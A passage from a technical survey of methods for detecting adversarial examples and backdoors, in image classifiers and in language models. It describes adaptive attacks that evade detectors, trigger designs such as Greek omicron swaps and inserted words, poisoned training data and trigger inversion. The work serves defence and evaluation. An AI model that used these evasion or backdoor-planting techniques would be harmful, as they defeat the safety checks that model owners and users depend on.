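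The other statistic measures how each input's features respond to noise. The detector adds faint random noise to 200 copies of the input and computes the covariance matrix of the features across the copies. It then compares the matrices from $X$ with those from $Y$. Attacked inputs often lie near a boundary between classes, where the features should be less stable. USAD combines the two statistics, weighting them by how they vary together on clean data.

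For the adaptive test, Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. The attacker looks for changes $\zeta_i$ to the inputs $x_i$, with correct labels $c_i$, that solve

$$\max_{\|\zeta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{i} L\left(f(x_i+\zeta_i), c_i\right) - T\left(\{x_i\}, \{x_i+\zeta_i\}\right)$$

where $f$ now stands for the whole classifier. The sum rewards wrong labels, and the last term penalises changes that the detector would notice. The table gives the share of attacked batches that each statistic flagged on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255. Each adaptive attack targets the statistic in its own row.

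| Statistic | Attack | Batch of 10 | Batch of 30 | Batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Fixed PGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spread | Adaptive PGD | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Response to noise | Fixed PGD | 0.49 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Response to noise | Adaptive PGD | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| USAD (both) | Fixed PGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| USAD (both) | Adaptive PGD | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Spread detects a fixed attack better than the other statistic does, but it is much worse against an adaptive attack, so a test using only a fixed attack would have ranked the two in the wrong order. Combining the two statistics appears very effective, but the attack used to test the combination was weak. It took only five steps, each a fifth of the perturbation budget, so a pixel value could reach the limit only by moving in the same direction at every step. The attack's objective also had no weight to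 balance fooling the classifier against evading the detector.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a harder test, following Carlini and Wagner. This attack took 200 steps per picture and looked for small changes that fool both the classifier and the detector. USAD flagged 44.8% of the batches, although all 50 inputs in each were attacked. They present this as a good result because a recent detector that judges inputs one at a time caught nothing under the equivalent attack. The comparison favours USAD, but 44.8% is a better guide than the table to how USAD would do against a determined attacker. This attack differs from the earlier one in more than its number of steps, so the extra steps may not explain the whole drop.

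USAD also has trouble when attacked inputs are rare, even if the attack is fixed. With PGD at a budget of 8/255 and one input in ten attacked, it flagged 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. With one in twenty attacked, it flagged at most 40% at any batch size, and with one in a hundred it did little better than its false positive rate. Zhou and colleagues explain this with an effective sample size,

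$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{nm}{n+m}$$

for $n$ reference inputs and a batch of $m$. Halving the share of attacked inputs requires about four times the effective sample size. Since their reference set had 100 pictures, $N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ stays below 100 however large the batch gets.

A harmless change in the data can also cause false positives. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs meant to resemble CIFAR-10, the false positive rate was about 8% for the response to noise and 10% for spread. Raising the thresholds reduced both rates to 1%, and each statistic still detected more than 99% of the batches attacked with fixed PGD.

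### Measuring the distance to clean neighbours

In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) study models that turn pictures and texts into vectors, called embeddings, so that a picture's embedding is close to its caption's. CLIP does this with separate networks for pictures and text. ALBEF and TCL add another network that combines their outputs into a joint embedding.

GeoDetect compares the embedding $z$ of a new picture with a batch of clean ones. Let $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ be the distances from $z$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours in that batch. The two scores that matter here are the nearest-neighbour distance and the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID):

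$$\mathrm{kNN}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j, \qquad \mathrm{LID}(z) = \left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

LID estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around $z$. If points are spread evenly, the number of points within distance $r$ of $z$ grows in proportion to $r$ along a line, $r^2$ on a flat surface and $r^d$ in $d$ dimensions. If all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance, the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0 and the estimate is large. This happens when an attack pushes an embedding away from the region where clean embeddings lie, because the gap to that region is then large compared with the distances between embeddings inside it.

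The nearest-neighbour detector applies a threshold to a single score from the picture network. The LID detector computes a score at several layers, including any joint layers, and combines the scores with a simple classifier trained on clean and attacked examples.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also argue mathematically that attacked embeddings lie farther from clean ones on average. The argument assumes that the attacker moves the embedding as far as possible from the clean distribution, which an attacker who knows the detector has good reason to avoid.

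Both scores detected fixed attacks on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP with an AUC above 0.99 on all five classification datasets. The adaptive tests used a different task, matching pictures to captions. The attacker maximised the usual attack objective minus 0.1 times the detector's score. To compute that score, the attacker used a different batch of clean pictures from the one the detector would use. The table gives the AUC on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs.

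| Model | Embedding attacked | kNN, fixed | kNN, adaptive | LID, fixed | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | Picture | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP (ViT) | Picture | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | Picture | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| ALBEF | Joint | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| TCL | Picture | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| TCL | Joint | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

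The nearest-neighbour detector does little better than guessing on ALBEF and TCL when the attacker takes the detector into account. On COCO, another set of captioned photographs, its AUC against such attacks was between 0.68 and 0.74. It also fails against fixed attacks on the joint embedding, probably because it uses only the picture's own embedding.

LID did better on COCO, with an adaptive AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust, but the two "joint" rows of the table cast doubt on this, because the LID detector's AUC there is higher under the adaptive attack than under the fixed one. An attacker who knows the detector can still use the fixed attack, so a competent adaptive attack should do at least as well. The higher AUC suggests that the adaptive attack was poor.

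Parts of the set-up may explain this. The set of nearest neighbours changes as the picture changes, which makes gradients through the score unreliable. In the CLIP tests, the attacker used 20 neighbours while the LID detector used 100. The adaptive tests on ALBEF and TCL also used smaller reference batches than the fixed tests did, so the columns for those models are not strictly comparable.

On the ViT version of CLIP, the same imperfect attack reduced LID from 0.99 to 0.32, well below guessing. This success is more informative than the failures because it shows that an attacker can lower the LID score, whereas a failure may only mean that nobody has yet found the right objective.

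### Checking the label with another model

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. They divide the training data into four parts: 20% for finding activation signatures, 50% for training the verifier, 15% for choosing its best version and 15% for setting thresholds. The classifier trains on the first two parts combined.

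For an input $x$, let $\hat y(x)$ be the classifier's label and $\pi(c \mid x)$ the probability that the verifier gives to class $c$. The detector's score is

$$A(x) = 1 - \pi\left(\hat y(x) \mid x\right)$$

and the detector rejects the input when

$$A(x) \ge \tau_{\hat y(x)}, \qquad \tau_c = \text{95th percentile of } A \text{ on clean calibration inputs labelled } c$$

For example, if the classifier returns "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 3%, the score is 0.97. Each class has its own threshold because the verifier is less accurate on some classes than others. The rule rejected between 5.1% and 5.6% of clean test inputs.

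The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, so at first the same attacks fool both. During training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far repeatedly generate pictures that the classifier puts in a chosen wrong class and that also mislead the current verifier. The verifier learns to give these pictures their original labels. The pictures also have to resemble the wrong class's activation signature, which is meant to make them harder to recognise. A class's signature is a typical pattern of up to 256 activations, the ones that best separate real members of the class from attacked pictures that the classifier puts there. The detector does not use signatures after training.

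The method applies training similar to the robust training of Mądry and colleagues to a separate model, which lets the owner keep the accuracy of an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 93% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 86% for the verifier.

All the tests used attackers who knew the detector, so there is no fixed-attack score to compare with the adaptive one. Each test used 1,000 attacked pictures that the classifier assigned to the attacker's chosen class, and the researchers repeated the main tests with three training runs. The $L_\infty$ attack was PGD with 80 steps and a budget of 8/255, and the $L_2$ attack was a version of Carlini–Wagner with a budget of 3.0. For attacks that fooled the classifier, the last two columns give the share that the detector accepted.

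| Dataset | AUC, $L_\infty$ | Accepted, $L_\infty$ | Accepted, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 0.81 | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 0.80 | 51% | 38% |

The $L_\infty$ test is more convincing than the one for GeoDetect, partly because it includes a check that the attack works. Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed the same kind of attack at four simpler detectors, such as one that uses only the classifier's confidence, and those accepted 97% to 100% of the attacked pictures. Because the attack works so well on those detectors, the verifier's rejection rate of 43% to 49% probably reflects a real strength. Even so, the verifier accepts more than half of the attacked pictures, and at a 1% false positive rate it catches only 22% to 29%.

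Two other $L_\infty$ attacks gave almost the same results. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe these attacks as unseen because training used only PGD, but one is a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically, and the other uses PGD to refine images from AutoAttack. The $L_2$ attack differs more from the training attack, and the detector almost stops working against it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

The much better $L_2$ result on STL-10 may be due to its larger pictures. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 or SVHN picture has an $L_2$ length of about 1.7, so a budget of 3.0 allows the attacker considerably larger changes than the verifier was trained on. STL-10 pictures are 96 by 96 pixels. If the researchers used them at full size, the same change has a length of about 5.2, which is more than the budget of 3.0.

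Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without adaptive training, which uses attacks aimed at the verifier, the AUC in a CIFAR-10 run fell from 0.82 to 0.01. Removing the signatures raised the average AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.79 to 0.83 and cut the share of accepted attacks from 57% to 51%. The protection therefore comes from the adaptive training, while the signatures mainly improve the verifier's accuracy on clean pictures.

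### Watching the sequence of queries

A black-box attacker has to find a successful picture by trial and error. In tests reported in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), two common attacks needed between 20,000 and 35,000 queries against an undefended model. Most of these queries are slight variations on one picture. A stateful detector records past queries and checks for this repetition, which a detector that judges each input alone cannot detect.

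The best-known system of this kind is Blacklight. It first rounds pixel values to coarse steps, so most small changes disappear. It then cuts the picture into short overlapping windows and passes each through a hash function, which turns data into a short code. Two windows get the same code if they are identical and unrelated codes if they differ even slightly. Blacklight keeps a sample of the codes as the picture's fingerprint and flags a new picture if it shares enough codes with an earlier one. Looking up codes is much faster than comparing whole pictures, so the system can search a long history.

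*Blacklight* (2020) reports near-perfect detection, negligible false positives and robustness to a range of adaptive countermeasures. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), by an outside team, reports that Blacklight had a detection rate of 0% against an attack adapted to its fingerprints.

Blacklight also flags harmless sequences of similar images. Lee and colleagues tested it on 100 sequences of camera stills in which the background barely changes. It flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. When they tuned it to flag none of these sequences, it detected only 53 and 41 of 100 attack sequences, respectively.

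Their own detector works in two phases. Phase 1 groups similar queries using fingerprints like Blacklight's, but it rounds more coarsely and adds secret randomness so that an attacker cannot easily predict which pictures will match. When a group reaches 15 queries, phase 2 tracks the model's confidence in the label of the first query across the group.

In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the confidence tends to drift as the attacker closes in on a wrong label. With camera stills it should vary without a pattern. Phase 2 checks for a pattern with the Ljung–Box test, whose usual form for a sequence of $n$ values is

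$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ steps apart, and $h$ is the largest $k$ considered. The detector flags the group if a $Q$ at least this large would occur by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

On both datasets, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 harmless ones, which included the camera stills and noisy copies of a single picture. In longer streams that mixed attacks with ordinary queries, the average true positive rate rounded to 100% on each dataset, and the false positive rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. The detector identified attacks within an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, long before they could succeed. The attacks did not adapt to avoid detection, except for one that other researchers had designed to evade Blacklight. A scene that changes steadily,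 such as a street at dusk, might also make confidence drift and cause false alarms.

For the adaptive test, Lee and colleagues used OARS, a 2023 method that probes a stateful detector to learn how different queries must be to avoid detection, then adjusts an existing attack to match. They combined OARS with two attacks and allowed 50,000 queries for each of 20 pictures per dataset. None of the attacks on the new detector succeeded. Against Blacklight, the same two attacks succeeded on 35% and 55% of the ImageNet pictures but failed on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 results do not distinguish the two detectors.

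With only 20 pictures, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. OARS is also a general method that predates the new detector. It adapts to the fingerprints by probing them, but it was not designed around the secret randomness.

Lee and colleagues argue that stronger adaptive attacks would struggle because Phase 1 is so strict that an attacker would have to add a great deal of noise to every query, and queries that noisy no longer help to find a small change that works. The test gives this some support, since OARS had to use about twice as much noise as it did against Blacklight. They accept that the result does not rule out a successful attack, but expect that one would need many more queries.

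The adaptive test covered only phase 1. The full detector raises an alarm only when a group of queries fails both checks, so an attacker who can hide the drift in confidence does not need to defeat the fingerprints. The detector also does nothing against an attacker who trains a substitute model, develops the adversarial example on that model and sends only the finished image.

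## Detecting trigger-carrying inputs and poisoned training samples

An adversarial example usually lies just past the boundary between two classes, but a trigger has to work on many different inputs. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) argues that triggered inputs therefore lie much farther from the boundary than adversarial examples do.

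A model-mutation test makes random changes to the classifier's weights and checks whether an input's label changes. Small changes alter the labels of many adversarial examples. Larger changes alter the labels of most clean inputs, but triggered inputs tend to keep theirs. An unusually unstable label therefore suggests an adversarial example, and an unusually stable one suggests a trigger. A detector that checks only for instability could classify a triggered input as exceptionally clean.

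### Disturbing the input

Three older methods established the main ways of using this dominance. Two alter an incoming image and check whether the model's prediction changes, and the third looks for poisoned samples in the training data.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the incoming picture with $N$ clean pictures chosen at random. They run the classifier on each blend and measure how uncertain its answers are, using the average entropy

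$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{n,i}\,\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

where $M$ is the number of classes and $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $i$ for blend $n$. The entropy is 0 when the classifier is certain and $\log_2 M$ when it finds every class equally likely, which is about 3.3 for ten classes. STRIP flags the picture if $H(x)$ is below a threshold.

Gao and colleagues blended a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the classifier's labels for the blends varied. When they added the trigger, a small square in the corner, to the same 8, the classifier labelled every blend as a 7, the attacker's target.

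Suppose a classifier divides its confidence between two classes for each of three blends. For a clean picture, the splits might be 50/50, 70/30 and 90/10. Their entropies are 1.00, 0.88 and 0.47, so the picture's score is the average, 0.78. For a triggered picture, the split might be 99/1 every time, giving a score of 0.08. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests the threshold was 0.28, so STRIP would flag only the triggered picture.

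The defender sets the threshold using only clean pictures, assuming their scores are normally distributed and choosing the value that 1% of them should fall below. With 100 blends per picture and a 1% false positive rate, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered pictures in each test on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with the square trigger. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and the check then took about 6 milliseconds, compared with nearly 5 for an ordinary classification.

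The formula measures the classifier's uncertainty about each blend and ignores whether the labels differ between blends, so a classifier that confidently gave every blend a different label would also score near zero. This may explain why the digits were harder, since clean digits scored only about 0.2 on average, compared with about 1.0 for clean CIFAR-10 pictures.

STRIP also depends on the trigger activating the backdoor regardless of what else is in the image. An attacker can train a backdoor that responds only when the trigger appears in images of certain classes, such as animals but not vehicles, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is not effective against such backdoors.

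They also tested an adaptive attack, where the attacker added blends of triggered pictures to the training data with random labels. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, but clean and triggered pictures now had similar entropies. Gao and colleagues point out that the entropy of clean pictures rose above 3.0, which would make an owner suspicious. The high entropy would expose the model as backdoored, but STRIP still could not separate triggered inputs from clean ones.

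Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, disturb the picture by making it brighter. They multiply every pixel value by each factor in a set $S$, such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cap the results at the maximum value. If $C(x)$ is the classifier's label for picture $x$, the score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{1}\left[C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\right]$$

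One detection method multiplies a picture's pixel values by each of five factors and scores how often the model's label stays the same. At a factor of 11, any value above a tenth of the maximum reaches the cap, so an ordinary picture loses most of its detail. A high score therefore suggests a trigger. The method needs only the model's labels, so a customer with black-box access can use it. However, five factors allow only six possible scores, and a clean picture that keeps its label at every factor gets the same score as a triggered one. A second version uses clean samples to adjust for classes whose pictures tend to keep their labels when scaled.

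Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUC for STRIP and for the version of SCALE-UP that uses no clean samples.

| Attack | Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| TUAP | Pattern over the whole picture, with correct labels | 0.671 | 0.816 |
| WaNet | Slight distortion of the picture | 0.475 | 0.918 |
| ISSBA | Hidden pattern that differs from picture to picture | 0.498 | 0.945 |

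STRIP does no better than guessing on WaNet and ISSBA, probably because blending destroys triggers that depend on fine detail, so the triggered picture behaves like a clean one.

SCALE-UP does well on all four fixed attacks but fails against an attacker who knows about it. Guo and colleagues trained a backdoored model to give brightened copies of triggered pictures their correct labels, and SCALE-UP's AUC fell to 0.467. Adding a little random noise to the picture often stopped this backdoor from working. A defender could therefore add noise to every input, although an attacker might be able to train the backdoor to withstand that too.

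### Poisoned samples in the training set

A model owner who has the training data can look for a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger. In the usual dirty-label attack, the poisoned pictures in a class have little in common with the clean ones except their label, and the trigger predicts that label. A network trained on the data amplifies this signal in its later layers, which shifts the features of the poisoned pictures in a shared direction. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses this shift to find the poisoned pictures.

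They first train a network on the suspect data. For each class, they take the feature vectors $R(x_i)$ from a late layer, subtract their average $\hat R$ and find the direction $v$ along which the vectors vary most, called the top singular vector. Each sample's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\right)^2$$

The owner chooses an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples and removes 1.5 times that many samples from each class, starting with the highest scores. The owner then trains a new network on the remaining samples.

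Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the direction $v$ separates the two groups. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average features of its clean and poisoned samples, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The separation works if

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The poisoned samples add a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2$ along the line between the two averages. When this added variance is large enough compared with the ordinary variance, $v$ points roughly along that line.

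The condition also shows why small attacks are harder to find. If an attacker poisons 5% of a class, the averages must be about $11\sigma$ apart to meet the condition. At 0.5%, or 25 of 5,000 pictures, the required distance rises to about $35\sigma$. The method can still work at smaller distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

In their main tests, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. When they added 500, one round of removal left at most seven. With 250, it left none in four of the eight tests but 57 in the worst, where the backdoor was also least reliable. After retraining, the trigger produced the target label at most one percentage point more often than in a network trained on clean data.

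Many of the removed pictures are clean. If the owner allows for 250 poisoned pictures in any class, the procedure deletes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 3,500 are clean. In the tests, accuracy after retraining was still between 92.2% and 93.0%, about the same as before.

Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses a similar score in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A review covered later includes re-runs of both spectral signatures and SCALE-UP.

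### Triggers inside a language model

A trigger in a language model can be any word or phrase, and the model's response may be a long passage instead of a single label. Recent work therefore looks for the trigger's effect on hidden activations. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a classifier that measures how far the activations lie along one fixed direction and compares the result with a threshold.

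Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, tested such probes on 40 language models with planted backdoors. Each backdoor had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response. The researchers inserted the trigger at a random point in a prompt, cut off the text after it and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). If $h(x)$ is this set of activations at some layer, the probe's score is

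$$s(x) = \left(\bar h_{\text{active}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}\right)\cdot h(x)$$

where $\bar h_{\text{active}}$ is the average over training prompts that contained the trigger and produced the planted response within 50 tokens. The second average, $\bar h_{\text{other}}$, covers all the other training prompts.

A probe could score well just by detecting the trigger's last word. To prevent this, the researchers also trained probes with clean prompts that ended in that word. At the model's input, where the probe has access to only the last word, these probes performed no better than chance. Their AUC rose over the first few layers and levelled off after about the fourth, so the model seems to detect the full trigger in its early layers.

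For each backdoor, the researchers took the probe's AUC at the best layer. The average was 0.998 when they had trained the model to give the planted response directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. The response's placement predicted the probe's performance much better than any other training setting did, including the number of training rounds and the share of poisoned data.

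There are two likely reasons for this. A model that must respond immediately has to have its next word ready at the end of the trigger, where the probe reads the activations. If the response can come later, the activations at that point don't need to change as much. The labelling may also matter, because the researchers labelled a triggered prompt inactive if it did not produce the response within 50 tokens. The probe therefore had to predict the response as well as detect the trigger, so the score of 0.865 may underestimate how well a probe could detect the trigger alone.

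Sparse autoencoders, which SAEgis uses to detect attacked pictures, give more detail than a single direction. Reese and colleagues tried them on a question-answering model with the trigger "playfully". They compared the features active on neutral words, such as a year, in texts with and without the trigger. The features differed, but they also differed when the text contained a harmless control word, so the result was inconclusive.

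Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found much clearer signals at the last token of the trigger. They studied two versions of Gaperon, an English and French language model, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Its training included harmless backdoors that make it continue an English prompt in French or German after a certain three-word phrase. They checked whether each feature was active on triggered prompts but inactive on ordinary text and translation requests. The translation requests help rule out features that simply respond to a change of language.

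In the larger model, the best single autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from the others with an F1 of 1.0 when about 1% of the examples in the autoencoders' training text contained a trigger. When only 0.02% did, the best F1 at the same layer was about 0.95, and in the smaller model it was about 0.87.

Antoun and colleagues then tested whether these features also control the behaviour. They turned off selected features in triggered prompts and, separately, added a feature's direction to prompts without a trigger. The results depended on the feature's location in the network. One feature in an attention component, which moves information between tokens, detected the French trigger perfectly, but adding its direction to clean prompts produced French only 1% of the time. Turning off the selected features at that site did not reduce the triggered switch to French.

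Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, had much more influence. In one test, switching off a selected group of these features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Adding one of these features to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, switching features off cut the rate from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because the model saw much less German than French in training.

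A detector can use any reliable side effect of the backdoor, even one that does not control the model's behaviour. Whether a feature controls the behaviour matters more against an adaptive attacker, who might be able to train a model that keeps the backdoor without the side effect. Neither these tests nor those of the linear probes included such an attacker.

### Scanning the prompt alone

A customer with black-box access cannot read hidden activations but can scan a prompt before sending it. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) tested four off-the-shelf scanners on triggers for models that generate both pictures and text. One trigger replaces every Latin "o" in the prompt with the Greek letter omicron, which looks the same. The others insert a common word such as "cool", "proud" or "smart". For each trigger, the researchers ran the scanners on 100 clean and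 100 triggered prompts.

Two of the scanners are classifiers for prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions, and they flagged almost nothing. A third looks for invisible characters and found nothing, since an omicron is visible. Only a classifier for meaningless text flagged many prompts, catching 70% of those with omicrons but just 4% to 6% of those with an inserted word. It flagged none of the 100 clean prompts, though with a sample that small, its false positive rate could be as high as about 3%.

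A rule against mixing Greek and Latin letters within a word would probably catch the omicron more reliably than any of these scanners. No similar rule would work for "cool", because the word appears in many harmless prompts. Using an ordinary word also makes the attack only slightly less effective. In tests of picture generation alone, the omicron produced the attacker's chosen content 58% of the time on average, compared with 53% for the inserted words.

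### Which methods need a known trigger

STRIP, SCALE-UP and spectral signatures need no known examples of the trigger, while the methods that use a language model's activations do.

| Method | Known triggered examples | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | None | Clean pictures, the model's class probabilities |
| SCALE-UP | None | The model's labels |
| Spectral signatures | None | The training data, an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples |
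| Linear probe | Needed to train the probe | Access to hidden activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Needed to choose the features | Access to hidden activations, a trained autoencoder |

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without any triggers, to imitate an auditor who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger phrase. At one layer, the best features still had an F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers used triggered prompts to pick those features from the tens of thousands in each autoencoder. A real auditor would not have such prompts, and so would not know which features to watch.

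A defender who knows the exact phrase can search each prompt for it, which takes less compute and is more reliable than using a probe. A probe would be more useful if it also caught triggers that its maker had never seen. Reese and colleagues trained a separate probe for each backdoor, so their results do not show whether a probe can do this. In Antoun and colleagues' larger model, 13 of the 27 layers they could compare had at least one feature that detected both the French and German triggers with an F1 of 0.8 or more. The smaller model had no such layers. This overlap is weak evidence that a probe would work on an unknown trigger, since both phrases are pseudo-Latin and have a similar effect.

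A defender with no triggered examples can create some by planting backdoors in a similar model, hoping that the suspect model reacts to its own trigger in the same way. Alternatively, the defender can use trigger inversion to recover a working trigger from the suspect model.

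## Scanning a trained classifier for a backdoor

Someone who downloads a trained image classifier usually has its weights and perhaps a few clean pictures of each class, but no picture containing the trigger and no idea what the trigger looks like. Guessing the trigger is hopeless, because even a patch of three by three colour pixels can take about $10^{65}$ forms and could sit anywhere in the picture. A scanner therefore has to look for evidence of a backdoor in the model itself, by trigger inversion or by weight analysis.

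### The smallest change that works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) gave trigger inversion the form that many later scanners build on. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target label. To make a clean classifier label every picture "dog", an attacker has to change a large part of each picture, because the change must outweigh everything else in it. If "dog" is the target of a backdoor, a change the size of the trigger is enough.

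For each class $t$, the scanner searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that send the clean pictures in a set $X$ to that class. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta, \qquad \min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x\in X} L(f(x'),t) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, $L$ is the classifier's loss, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values. The first term steers the search toward patterns that produce the label $t$, and the second keeps the mask small. The scanner adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures are classified as $t$. It then records the size of the mask and moves on to the next class.

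Suppose a classifier has ten classes and the search returns masks of size 95, 100, 102, 98, 105, 99, 101, 97, 103 and 20. The median is 99.5. The median distance from that value, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 2.5. The anomaly index of a class with mask size $s_i$ is

$$\frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\mathrm{MAD}}$$

where the constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The last class has an index of $79.5/3.71$, or about 21, and the usual threshold is 2. The class with a mask of 105 comes next at about 1.5, and the scanner would ignore it anyway because only unusually small masks are suspicious. Using medians makes the test much sharper. Measured from the mean, the last class would be only 3 standard deviations out, because it inflates the standard deviation.

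Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored classifiers for digits, traffic signs and faces. Each had an anomaly index above 3, while the matching clean models scored below 2. In a model that recognises 1,283 people, the method found the target class but also wrongly flagged 23 other classes.

The recovered pattern can differ from the attacker's. On handwritten digits, it appeared in the same corner as the real trigger and was slightly smaller. In one face classifier, the real trigger had a mask size of 3,481, but the scanner found a working pattern of size 311 in a different part of the picture. Such a pattern is enough to show that the model has a backdoor, but the owner learns little from it about what to look for in incoming pictures.

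The outlier test assumes that most classes are clean. If five of the ten classes had masks of 20 and the other five had masks of 100, the median would be 60, the MAD would be 40, and every class would have an index of 0.67. On a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, the test became unreliable once more than eight classes had backdoors. The infected classes still had smaller masks than the clean ones, so a person reading the list might have noticed them.

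The scanner misses large triggers because the smallest working mask grows with the trigger. On the 32-pixel-wide traffic sign images, it missed white squares wider than 14 pixels. It can also miss a backdoor that works only on pictures from one class, since no small mask then sends all pictures to the target class. Wang and colleagues propose searching every pair of source and target classes, which worked in a test on digits but multiplies the computation by the number of classes.

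Scanning already takes a long time. One search took about 15 seconds on the classifier with 1,283 people, the whole model took 5.2 hours, and a full scan of the largest models could take 17 days. The 5.2 hours fell to 1.3 when each search was stopped early and completed only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample. K-Arm, a later scanner that Reese and colleagues describe, works on one class at a time and prioritises those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It took 62% to 99% less time than scanners that complete the search for every class.

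### Triggers with a plausible shape

A small mask can still consist of scattered pixels that don't resemble a sticker. Such a pattern may exploit a weakness to adversarial examples that clean models also have. TopoTrigger, another method in Reese and colleagues' report, therefore penalises masks made of many separate pieces.

It identifies the pieces with persistent homology, a technique from topology. As a threshold drops through the mask's values, islands of pixels above it appear and later merge. An island that lasts over a wide range of thresholds counts as a real piece. The penalty pushes the search towards fewer such pieces, and so towards a compact patch.

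TopoTrigger also runs several searches and rewards candidates that differ from one another, which raises the chance that one of them matches the real trigger. It then describes the candidates by their shape, colour, number of pieces and success in changing labels. A neural network trained on models known to be clean or backdoored uses this description to classify the scanned model. Accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of these reference models. Neural Cleanse needs no reference models, which is one of its main advantages over TopoTrigger. TopoTrigger's preference for compact patches also makes it much better suited to detecting stickers than distortions such as WaNet's.

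### Triggers made of words

Gradient search requires an input that can change in small steps, so it cannot be applied directly to words. A text classifier splits a sentence into tokens and looks up an embedding for each one. A scan can compute gradients that show how to change the embeddings, but it cannot compute them for the words themselves because the lookup is not differentiable.

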